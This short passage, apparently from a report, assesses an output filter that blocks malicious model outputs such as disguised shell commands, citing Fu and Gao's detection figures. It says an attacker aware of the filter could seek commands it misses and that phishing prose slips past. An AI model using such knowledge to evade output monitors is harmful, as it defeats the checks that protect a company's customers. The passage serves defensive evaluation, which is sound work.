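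An output filter adds some protection. Fu and Gao report that theirs stopped 144 of 145 malicious outputs and blocked no harmless ones. A version that looks for suspicious operations, such as sending a downloaded file straight to the command line, also caught all six disguised commands they tried, but that is a small sample, and an attacker who knows the filter could look for a command it misses. The filter doesn't detect phishing messages written in ordinary language, so a company that lets a model write to its customers may still need someone to read the messages before they're sent.
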